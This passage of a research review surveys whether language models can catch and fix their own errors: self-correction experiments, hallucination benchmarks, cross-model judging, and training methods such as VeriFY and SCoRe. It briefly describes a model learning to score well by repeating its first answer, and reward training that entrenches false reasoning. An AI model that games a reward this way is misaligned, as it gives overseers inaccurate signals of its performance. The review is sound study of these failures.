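Larger models made fewer errors that varied when the question was asked again, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. The comparison covered Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, all well behind the leading models of 2026. If the pattern holds, repeated errors, which asking again can't reveal, will make up a growing share of a model's remaining errors.

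A second model can help expose repeated errors, as the last row of the table shows. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B had repeated one. This is no longer a self-check, since the second model provides outside evidence. Rephrasing the question might also expose some repeated errors, using only the original model. Kim, Gal and colleagues found that rewording often produced the right answer, whereas Tan and colleagues kept the wording fixed.

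### Where the likeness to conflict ends

The closest counterpart to conflict in speech is the margin between a model's most probable token and its second most probable. Goel and colleagues measured this margin and five other signs of uncertainty, and none of those they report detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.70. However, they measured the text that the model wrote after the planted error, so they did not test whether candidate tokens compete closely when a model makes its own error.

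A small lead for the top candidate is also weaker evidence of error in a model than in picture naming. Someone naming a drawing of a cat usually has one right word, so a close competitor makes an error more likely. A model asked for the capital of France may give similar probabilities to starting with "Paris" and starting with "The", and both can lead to a correct answer. Semantic entropy removes this ambiguity by comparing the meanings of several finished answers, whereas conflict between words arises within a single attempt, before the speaker has said anything.

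The errors also have different causes. In the conflict model, noise produces most of an undamaged speaker's errors. Kumaran's experiment had no such noise, because Gemma always chose its most probable token, but Gemma still got a quarter of the questions wrong. Those errors came from what Gemma had learned or failed to learn. A model can favor a well-learned false fact over the alternatives as strongly as it favors a true one, and a monitor that relies on close competition between answers will then miss the error.

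## Whether self-checks catch invented facts, and whether stronger models check better

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime, claiming that it equals 13 × 745. The product is actually 9,685. The last digits are enough to show the mistake, since 3 × 5 is 15 and the product must end in 5. GPT-4 needed no further information to find the mistake, because both factors were in its answer and it could do the multiplication again.

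An invented date is harder to check. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for a researcher's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three wrong dates in three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each is a real date, and none conflicts with the question. To detect the error, the model would need the correct date, and if it had that, it would probably have given it.

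The model could still reject the date by recognising that it was guessing. A guessed birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, so a model can reject it as almost certainly wrong without having the true date. Here, asking three times produced conflicting answers, which showed that the model was guessing. Prediction 1, that checks fail where the model couldn't recognise the error in anyone's text, therefore applies to an invented fact only if the model also fails to detect that it was guessing.

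Longer inventions contain more details that a checker can compare. An invented court opinion like *Varghese* has parties, dates and a sequence of events, which can contradict one another. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes false claims that break the rules of arithmetic or conflict with cited evidence from those that take the same expertise to recognise as to answer correctly.

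### Claims that models reject when asked separately

Zhang and colleagues put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third were about prime numbers, a third asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third asked whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 was right 17% of the time.

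The researchers then took the false claims from these justifications and asked the same model about them in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

Some of these claims were about facts. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked whether Hale had studied there, it answered no and correctly named Bowdoin College. GPT-4 evidently had this fact but didn't use it when the question left out Hale's name. An answer can contain a cue that the question lacked, so a model can catch some factual errors by checking its answers. The birthday question already named the person, so the answer added no such cue.

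The researchers asked the models to check only false claims, so they couldn't measure how often the models would reject true ones. A habit of answering "no" would have helped with the prime numbers, where the models had first wrongly answered "no" and the right verdict on the check was also "no". It can't explain the result for senators, because the models had first wrongly answered "yes" to those questions.

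Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to early commitment. A model that starts with "yes" or "no" commits to an answer before working it out, then justifies that answer. When they told the models to think step by step first, the errors about senators disappeared, and error rates fell to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. Many newer models reason before answering without such a prompt, so this failure should now be rarer. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong in the step-by-step experiment, its reasoning nearly always contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

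### Early attempts at self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a less targeted check, in which a model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On 100 factual questions that it had to answer from memory, its accuracy stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after the second. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

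Earlier researchers had reported gains on the same tests, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The gain shows how much a perfect check would help, but it doesn't show whether the model can check its own answers. A model that may keep changing its answer until it is right will improve on a multiple-choice test even by guessing.

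Huang and colleagues also compared revision with other uses of the same amount of computing. Taking the most common of nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in arithmetic from 76.7% to 88.2%, while a debate among copies of the model, also with nine responses, reached 83.0%. Self-correction methods should therefore be judged against a simple vote as well as the model's first answer.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks, except those where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is the same advantage GPT-4 had with Hale. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of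 running code, or after fine-tuning, often on more than 100,000 examples.

### Newer models on puzzles and expert questions

In June 2026, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that revision improved accuracy on most tasks. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) puzzles. A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and the solver has to find values that satisfy all of them. With 20 variables there are more than a million possible combinations, but checking one proposed solution takes a single pass through the list.

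They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the share of each model's wrong first answers that became right and the share of its right first answers that became wrong. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.

| Model | SAT errors repaired | SAT right answers spoiled | HLE errors repaired | HLE right answers spoiled |
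|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT the models corrected at least half of their errors and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. On HLE every model's accuracy also rose, by 1 to 7 percentage points, but mainly because there were so many wrong answers to change. Claude Haiku 4.5 began with 22 right answers out of 200. It changed 17 of them to wrong answers and corrected 22 of the 178 wrong ones. Its second answer was right 23% of the time when the first had been right and 12% when the first had been wrong, so it was close to a fresh guess. A model whose first answers were mostly right would lose much of its accuracy by revising them this way.

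Stav and colleagues report spoiled answers as a share of all questions, which makes the damage look smaller. The share was at most 2.1% on SAT and up to 13.25% on HLE and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of 23 kinds of difficult problem. They had two other models rate how easy the answers to each BBEH task are to check. Tasks with easier-to-check answers showed larger gains on average (a correlation of 0.65). Accuracy fell by 2.5 points on questions about sport and by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where the model has little to check an answer against.

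Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gains. The largest gain on BBEH, 16.2 points, came on logic-grid puzzles, which the raters scored below the midpoint for ease of checking but near the top for the amount of reasoning required. A second attempt may help on these puzzles even without a good check. The researchers did not compare revision with voting among several answers, so Huang and colleagues' objection about computing time still stands.

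The SAT gains may also come partly from the instructions. The revision prompt told the models to go through the conditions one at a time, while the first prompt only told them to satisfy every condition. Huang and colleagues had found that such differences mattered when models had to write text containing a given set of words. Once the first prompt stated that requirement clearly, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1%.

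Revision can also make answers worse in tasks where no answer is strictly right. In Codenames, a game of one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, though not all of them significantly.

### What current models do when they don't know

Neither SAT nor HLE isolates invented facts. A more direct source is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), a test of factual recall that lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all wrong, partial and declined answers. This measures whether models withhold guesses, not whether they would reject guesses they had already made, but both depend on models recognising what they don't know.

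Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is 69% of those it didn't get right. By the same arithmetic, Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Carbon but much less likely to decline to answer when it didn't have the right answer. Roughly one in four of the answers Fable 5.1 gave was wrong, compared with one in 14 for Carbon.

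This is evidence against a simple version of prediction 3, that checking worsens as answering worsens. But a low hallucination rate may reflect caution more than good judgement, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate doesn't measure how many correct answers a cautious model withheld.

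Anthropic describes such a trade-off between two of its models. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. This could have happened without any change in how well the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right.

Models have improved on the two abilities combined. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the original test, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a version without some questions that the testers had removed because they had become too easy. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

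Recent models can also find false facts in other models' writing. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on thousands of labelled texts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and sound texts, was 82% for claims that contradict known facts, 82% for fabricated claims and 77% for contradictions within a text. For a yes-or-no check, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC.

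The comparison between 82% and 77% is only weak evidence against the idea that facts are harder to check than reasoning. The texts with factual errors came from ChatGPT, Llama and GPT-4o, all weaker than the judge, which probably knew many of the facts they got wrong. A model checking facts it invented itself does not have this advantage. The different kinds of error also came from different collections, and GPT-4o had inserted some of the errors deliberately.

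A model's stated confidence is no more dependable when the question gives it nothing to verify. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and sexes. For five of the six, including some released in 2026, confidence did not rise with accuracy. The test used only three texts, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. When given the answers without any background, DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and the most confident. After it was given the correct matches, it attributed many of its errors to stereotyping, a fluent account of a fault it had not detected, much like ChatGPT's apology to Schwartz.

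Training models to question their answers before giving them may reduce the number of false answers. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports reductions of 9.7% to 53.3%.

### False facts that training makes stick

Training can also make an invented fact harder to catch later. Many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some of a model's attempts and makes similar ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning that led to it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, November 2026) gives the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts this and then answers the question correctly, so the reward reinforces the whole passage, including the false statement.

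They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on questions about stories and on trivia. From correct attempts they collected false statements, and turned each into a multiple-choice question whose options included the model's false claim and three plausible alternatives. Then they tested saved copies of the model from before and after the attempt. The memorisation score for a false claim is:

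score = average rate of choosing it in later copies − rate of choosing it in the last copy before the attempt

If a model did not choose a claim just before the attempt but chose it in three of the five later copies, the score is 0.6. Scores averaged 4.83 percentage points for false claims that training had reinforced and 0.17 for claims from questions outside the training set. The effect is modest, but it appeared in all six models on both sets of questions. It also persisted through a further round of training. It was strongest on the hardest questions, where correct attempts are rare and the training method rewards each one more heavily.

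Retracted and unretracted claims scored almost the same on the trivia questions, differing by at most 0.18 points in any model. A retraction is a successful self-check within that attempt, but the training still made the model more likely to choose the retracted claim.

In another version of the test, the correct answer was "none of the above". Before the training reinforced a false claim, the models chose it 16% to 42% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Afterwards they chose it 7.23 percentage points less often on average. This is the closest the experiment came to a self-check, since choosing "none of the above" requires the model to reject its own invention.

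Atmakuru and Goyal did not ask the models to review free-form answers, so the effect on such reviews has to be inferred. If training turns one of several varying guesses, like the three birthdays, into a preferred answer, repeated questions should produce more agreement, and in a true-or-false check the model may label the claim true because it is familiar. The error would then resemble the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found very hard to detect. The five-point score means that a later check isn't always independent of earlier mistakes, though it doesn't show that this happens to most invented facts.

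### The accuracy-correction paradox

In Li's January 2026 experiment on grade-school arithmetic, the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its own errors. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems and corrected 16.7% of its errors when asked to verify its work. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 29.1%. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. It is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if production and checking depend on the same abilities, which should make stronger models better at finding their own errors.

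The paradox rests on very few errors, since DeepSeek made only 30 and corrected five of them. Three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap was much clearer when Li let the models verify and solve again for up to three rounds. DeepSeek then corrected 20% of its errors and GPT-3.5 corrected 68%. But Li gave the models only their wrong answers to revise. This favors a model that readily changes its answers, because the correction rate leaves out any right answers it would have made wrong.

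The models' rate of error detection neither rose nor fell consistently with their accuracy. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors, DeepSeek 57% and Claude 3 Haiku 10%, though Li did not measure false alarms. All three models are old by late-2026 standards.

Li attributes the paradox to stronger models making "deeper" errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, while 77% of DeepSeek's involved misunderstanding the problem or faulty logic. A stronger model avoids most of the easy mistakes, so its remaining errors tend to be harder to correct. The hypothetical figures below show how this could produce the paradox even if the stronger model were better at correcting every kind of error.

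| | Calculation mistakes corrected | Misunderstandings corrected | All errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40 of 80 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Stronger model | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |

Li's data allow a rough test. Suppose all three models corrected 36% of their calculation mistakes and 11% of their other errors. GPT-3.5 would then correct about 27% of its errors overall and DeepSeek about 17%, as they did. But one can usually find two rates that fit two models, so only the third model tests the assumption. At these rates, Claude 3 Haiku should have corrected about 20% of its errors, but it corrected 29%. The mix of errors may explain part of the pattern, but the models must also have differed in how well they corrected each kind, or in how accurately they classified their own errors.

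Results from Stav and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may also repair a smaller share of its errors partly because it changes fewer answers. On the BBEH problems that weren't multiple-choice, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate model and changed the fewest answers. It repaired only 9% of its errors, compared with 14% to 24% for the other models, but it also changed only 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 7% to 25%. On the multiple-choice problems, it was again the most accurate but repaired a larger share of its errors than three of the other four models, so the paradox is not a general rule.

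### Better checkers and harder errors

An experimenter can separate a model's skill at checking from the difficulty of its errors by having many models judge the same solutions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each judge reasoned about an answer before calling it correct or incorrect.

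Models that solved more problems were also better judges overall, which fits prediction 3. The exception was hard problems, on which stronger judges were hardly better than weaker ones. In mathematics, balanced accuracy on these problems levelled off at around 0.65.

The same judge, Qwen2.5 72B, was much worse at catching stronger models' errors. It rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the models only on problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so harder problems don't explain the difference. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. Qwen2.5 may also have been lenient towards Qwen3 because they belong to the same family, but the pattern held for nearly all the judges and in all three subjects.

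As a model improves, it fails on fewer easy problems, and its remaining mistakes are more convincing. Its checking may improve too, but a self-check is always applied to the errors of a model exactly as strong as the checker. Self-checks can therefore catch a smaller share of their own model's errors from one generation to the next, even if they improve on a fixed set of answers.

Zhou and colleagues also found that judges were more likely to reject correct solutions when problems were harder, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. More false alarms without more detection mean a lower AUROC. This matches prediction 3, but the production theory attributed patients' failures to missed errors, while the extra failures here were false alarms.

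The judges' reasoning suggests why. They often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the solution they were judging. On hard problems their own answer was more often wrong, and they then rejected correct solutions that disagreed with it. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrong rejections involved such a mistake. This kind of check can't be more reliable than the judge's own answer, so it also helps little with a birthday the model doesn't know.

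Models can still catch some of their own errors when they check their work step by step. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge each step of their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. Those shares would be equal if a model approved every step, so the models must have flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. By contrast, the small models in Tsui's test reached the right answer for only 4% to 11% of their own natural errors.

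Selection should affect patients too. As TK's speech recovered, the words he still got wrong were presumably the harder ones for him, yet he showed awareness of a larger share of his failures. This may be because a neologism sounds like a non-word however hard the target word was to retrieve. When a strong model fails on a hard problem, however, recognising the error may require the same insight that it lacked when it answered.

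## Whether checking can be improved apart from answering

CM's therapy improved his judgements of his own words but not his naming. Prediction 4 is that some treatment could do the same for a language model. An accuracy score can't show this by itself. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Training could raise its accuracy to 76% in any of these ways:

- The model gets 760 right at the first attempt and never revises an answer.
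- It still gets 700 right at first, but finds and corrects 60 of its errors.
- It declines 100 questions, 84 of which it would have got wrong, and gets 684 of the other 900 right.

A model can give better first answers without checking them. Declining to answer may reflect better checking, but only if the model mostly declines questions it would have got wrong. If a model that gets 70% of questions right declined 100 at random, it would lose about 70 right answers, and its accuracy on the rest would stay at about 70%.

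### "Wait" and 5,306 examples

Tsui tried two ways of reducing the own-error blind spot. The simpler one was to add "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn and let the model continue. This cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Correction of trivial errors rose from 50% to 96%, of word-problem errors from 18% to 80%, and of real errors in harder problems from 20% to 50%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

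Adding the single word "Wait" gives the models no mathematical knowledge, so they must already have been able to correct most of these errors. But Tsui suggests that it works because models have learned to associate such words with reconsidering what came before, so adding it in effect tells the model that something may be wrong.

For the other remedy, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a public collection of text by reasoning models, which often includes doubts and corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0%. Ordinary training data seldom contains such doubts and corrections. In the five ordinary collections that Tsui examined, the median example had no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two large collections of reasoning text were 30 and 170.

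More than 98% of the 5,306 examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors. It had apparently learned a general habit of correction. By contrast, almost all of CM's improvement was on the words he had practised.

The 76.0% figure overstates the improvement because the blind spot is a ratio. After training, Llama corrected more errors in its own turn but fewer of the user's errors on two of the three sets of problems.

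| Problems | Own turn, before | Own turn, after | User's turn, before | User's turn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| Word problems | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Harder problems | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

The blind spot fell to 9% on trivial questions and 35% on word problems. If correction in the user's turn had stayed the same, it would have fallen only to 22% and 44%. The gain in correction in the model's own turn is still large.

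Tsui's test contains no correct answers, so it can't show whether either remedy makes models replace correct answers with wrong ones. The low-confidence tags in Theron's experiment made models abandon correct work, and "Wait" could do the same. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 word problems right and "Wait" lets it fix 61 of its 100 errors. Spoiling 7% of the correct answers would cancel the gain.

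Tsui's models recovered from only about a tenth of their natural errors at best, so for these errors even fewer false alarms would cancel the benefit. If "Wait" fixed only 10 of the 100 errors, the gain would disappear once it also made just over 1% of the correct answers wrong.

### Teaching a model to question its facts

VeriFY, the method that *Do I Really Know?* introduced in February 2026, trains a model to withhold an answer that doesn't survive further questions. The researchers built each training example from a trivia question:

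1. The model answers the question. Asked for the capital of Canada, it might say Toronto.
2. A larger model writes a question that tests this answer. It may rephrase the original ("What Canadian city serves as the official seat of the national government?") or ask about history ("When and why was Toronto chosen as the capital of Canada?").
3. The model answers the test question without seeing its first answer.
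4. It answers the original question again, this time with the test question and its reply in view.
5. A judge decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer. If they don't, it ends with a statement that the model doesn't know.

Training on these examples teaches the model to write the whole sequence itself, including the test question. The examples contain false answers, which training could reinforce, as Atmakuru and Goyal found with false statements in reasoning. The researchers therefore left the false answers in the text but did not train the model to reproduce them.

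In one example, the model answers that Eisenhower was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. When the question is reworded, it correctly answers Truman. It then detects the conflict and declines to answer, even though it has just produced the right name. The method trains the model to detect errors and withhold answers, but not to correct them.

The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. "Repeated asking" means that the untrained model answered several more times and withheld its original answer unless at least half of the repeats agreed with it. "Refusal training" means training the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong.

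| Questions | Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | None | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Trivia | Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Trivia | Repeated asking | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| Trivia | VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| HotpotQA | None | 37.0% | 46.7% | 16.3% |
| HotpotQA | VeriFY | 30.2% | 23.7% | 46.1% |

For every 1,000 trivia questions, VeriFY removed 123 wrong answers and lost a net 27 right ones. The model declined 48 questions it had previously answered correctly, but it also got some new ones right. Declining the same number of extra questions at random would have avoided only about 34 wrong answers and lost about 117 right ones, so the model had not just become more cautious. The 56% fall in wrong answers is above the range of 9.7% to 53.3% given in the paper's abstract.

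The drawbacks were greater on HotpotQA, a dataset not used in training, where the model lost nearly a fifth of its right answers and declined to answer almost half of the questions.

Repeated asking worked nearly as well as VeriFY on trivia, without any training. VeriFY mostly taught this model to do in one response what an experimenter could already do by asking again. VeriFY's benefit was clearer for Qwen2.5 3B, whose share of correct answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8% with repeated asking but only to 50.0% with VeriFY. The researchers found that small models often couldn't reliably tell whether two answers agreed.

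The model also needs examples of its own uncertainty. After training on examples made with Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B declined only 1.5% of the trivia questions. If VeriFY taught only a cautious style, another model's examples should have worked better.

The researchers kept a wrong first answer as a training example only if the second answer disagreed with it, so the model never practised rejecting errors that it repeats. Tan and colleagues found that these errors are the hardest to detect. For example, a false birthday given every time would probably pass the model's own check.

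### Rewarding a better second attempt

VeriFY's examples end in an answer or a refusal, but developers would also like a model to repair its mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that training Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful repairs taught it something other than how to repair its mistakes.

Before training, the model got 52.6% of mathematics problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% after being told to correct any error. Its revisions changed 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. After training on wrong solutions paired with right ones, it changed 5.4% from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong, so it had mainly learned to leave right answers alone. When the researchers added examples in which both attempts were right, the second attempt stopped changing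 any result.

One cause was that the model learned to fix the errors in its training data but not the new ones it made. As training went on, it corrected more of the original model's answers and fewer of its own, which resembles the gap between planted and natural errors. The other cause was that a model can score well by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it.

SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, so the errors it practises on change as the model does. In the first stage, training rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model can gain only by revising well. In the second stage, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. In mathematics, revising lowered the original model's score by 11.2 percentage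 points and raised the trained model's by about 4.4, so most of the 15.6-point improvement came from eliminating the original loss.

### What reasoning models do when they check

Training has produced self-correction in reasoning models without rewarding a separate second attempt. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that includes a correction of an earlier mistake is more likely to be rewarded, so training also reinforces phrases such as "Wait" that introduce the correction.

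Self-correction is common in reasoning models. Kim, Luo and colleagues looked for solutions that took a wrong path, corrected it and reached the right answer. They found fewer than 50 from each of six ordinary models, and between 622 and 755 from each of four reasoning models.

Most visible checking, however, repeats an answer the model has already reached. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another model to find every point where a solution stated a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next. In more than 90% of cases, the later text kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. The share of cases in which it corrected a wrong answer was mostly under 2%.

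This rate is low partly because the first answer was often right and needed no correction. The overall gain in accuracy is more informative. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If 80% of the first answers were right, a gain of 2 points would amount to a tenth of the errors. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though errors are more likely on hard ones.

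Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on solutions that stopped after the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later corrections for 0.3, so training that looked like practice in checking had mostly improved answering.

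Kang and colleagues didn't count doubts that a model expresses before its first answer, which can still be useful. Kim, Luo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct solutions, which it had been told to write without expressing doubt. Its score on a 30-problem competition fell from 24 to 13. The training may also have harmed the model in other ways, but a loss this large is hard to explain if expressing doubt didn't help it solve problems. The models in both studies are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may check more effectively.

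### Training one ability without the other

Testing prediction 4 directly requires training a model only to check answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three small Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving mathematics problems and another only for judging whether its own solutions were right. The second copy judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't succeed by approving everything.

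The table shows how often each copy correctly judged another model's solutions, and how often it solved problems itself.

| Model | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to check | Answering, trained to answer | Answering, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

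Training the models to answer didn't reliably make them better judges. It had almost no effect on the smallest, made the middle one worse and helped the largest. Training them to check made all three better judges, and they solved about as many problems as the copies trained to answer. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that giving a much more capable reasoning model practice in judging its own work improved its answers.

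So one ability can improve without the other, but in the opposite direction from CM. He became a better judge without naming more pictures, whereas these models became better at both, probably because a model often judges a solution by solving the problem itself, as Zhou and colleagues observed. Practice at judging is then also practice at solving. CM spoke very little in his therapy, so he had much less practice at producing the words.

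Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) came closer to CM's result in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to answer a question, argue against that answer in a separate context, judge the argument, and then answer again. They rewarded correct answers and correct judgements, but never the opposing argument. They penalised the models for giving up a right answer and for rejecting a valid challenge.

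Abbasloo and Cheng then tested the models on 327 questions against 17 challengers, some of which argued for the right answer and some for a wrong one. The trained Qwen ended up with the right answer 12.3 percentage points more often than before. About 11 points of this gain came from better decisions after the challenge, and about 1.3 came from better first answers and other changes in the mix of cases. For Gemma, better decisions accounted for 14.8 of the 15.4 points gained. When they trained the same models with SCoRe, first answers improved but decisions after a challenge did not.

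Some of Qwen's gain came from rejecting more challenges, whether they were valid or not. Before training, it kept 53% of its right answers against wrong challenges and accepted 84% of valid ones. Afterwards, it kept 89% but accepted only 53%. The average of the two rates rose only from 69% to 71%, so the size of its gain depends heavily on how often the challengers were wrong. Gemma's average rose from 59% to 72%, which is much better evidence that it had improved at telling valid challenges from wrong ones. This is good support for prediction 4, although the models were responding to an opponent, not checking their work unprompted.

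### Evidence from outside the model

All of these methods used an answer key to train the model, either by showing it which answers were right or by rewarding right answers. The model no longer has the key after training. It may keep a habit of checking or a better sense of when it is guessing, but neither gives it a fact that it never learned.

Kim, Luo and colleagues express the difference mathematically. Let *Y* be the right answer, *s* everything the model has read and written so far, and *o* an observation from outside, such as a search result. The observation's average value is *H*(*Y* | *s*) − *H*(*Y* | *s*, *o*), where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about *Y*.

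DeepSeek-V3 didn't know the researcher's birthday. If all 365 dates are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Suppose a search finds a page that gives a date, that such pages are right 95% of the time, and that their errors are spread evenly over the other dates. The page reduces the uncertainty to about 0.7 bits. Being told only that the first guess was wrong rules out one date and leaves the uncertainty at about 8.5 bits.

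Asking the model to reread its guess helps even less. Its next output depends on the question, its weights and chance, none of which contains the date. Rereading helps only when the weights contain the fact, as when GPT-4 recognised that Hale had not attended the University of Pennsylvania. Training could teach the model the birthday, but that would improve its answers rather than its ability to check them.

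Outside evidence comes in different kinds, and each leaves some errors undetected.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A fact or document that the model never learned | The source is wrong or concerns someone else |
| Running code | What a program does with particular inputs | The program fails on inputs that nobody tried |
| Proof checker | Whether each step follows from the stated assumptions | The proof is valid but the statement isn't the one intended |

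Running code can reveal a miscalculation, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step that the model would accept, but only a search could supply the birthday. Searching the legal databases that ChatGPT named would also have helped Schwartz, because neither could have contained *Varghese*.

A model also has to judge the evidence it receives. The untrained Qwen3 8B gave up nearly half of its right answers when a challenger argued for a wrong one, and it might accept a false web page just as readily. Training can help. Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of Qwen the same first answers and the same opposing arguments, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash. The version trained on its own objections settled on the right answer 66.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the untrained model and 51.6% for the one trained with SCoRe.
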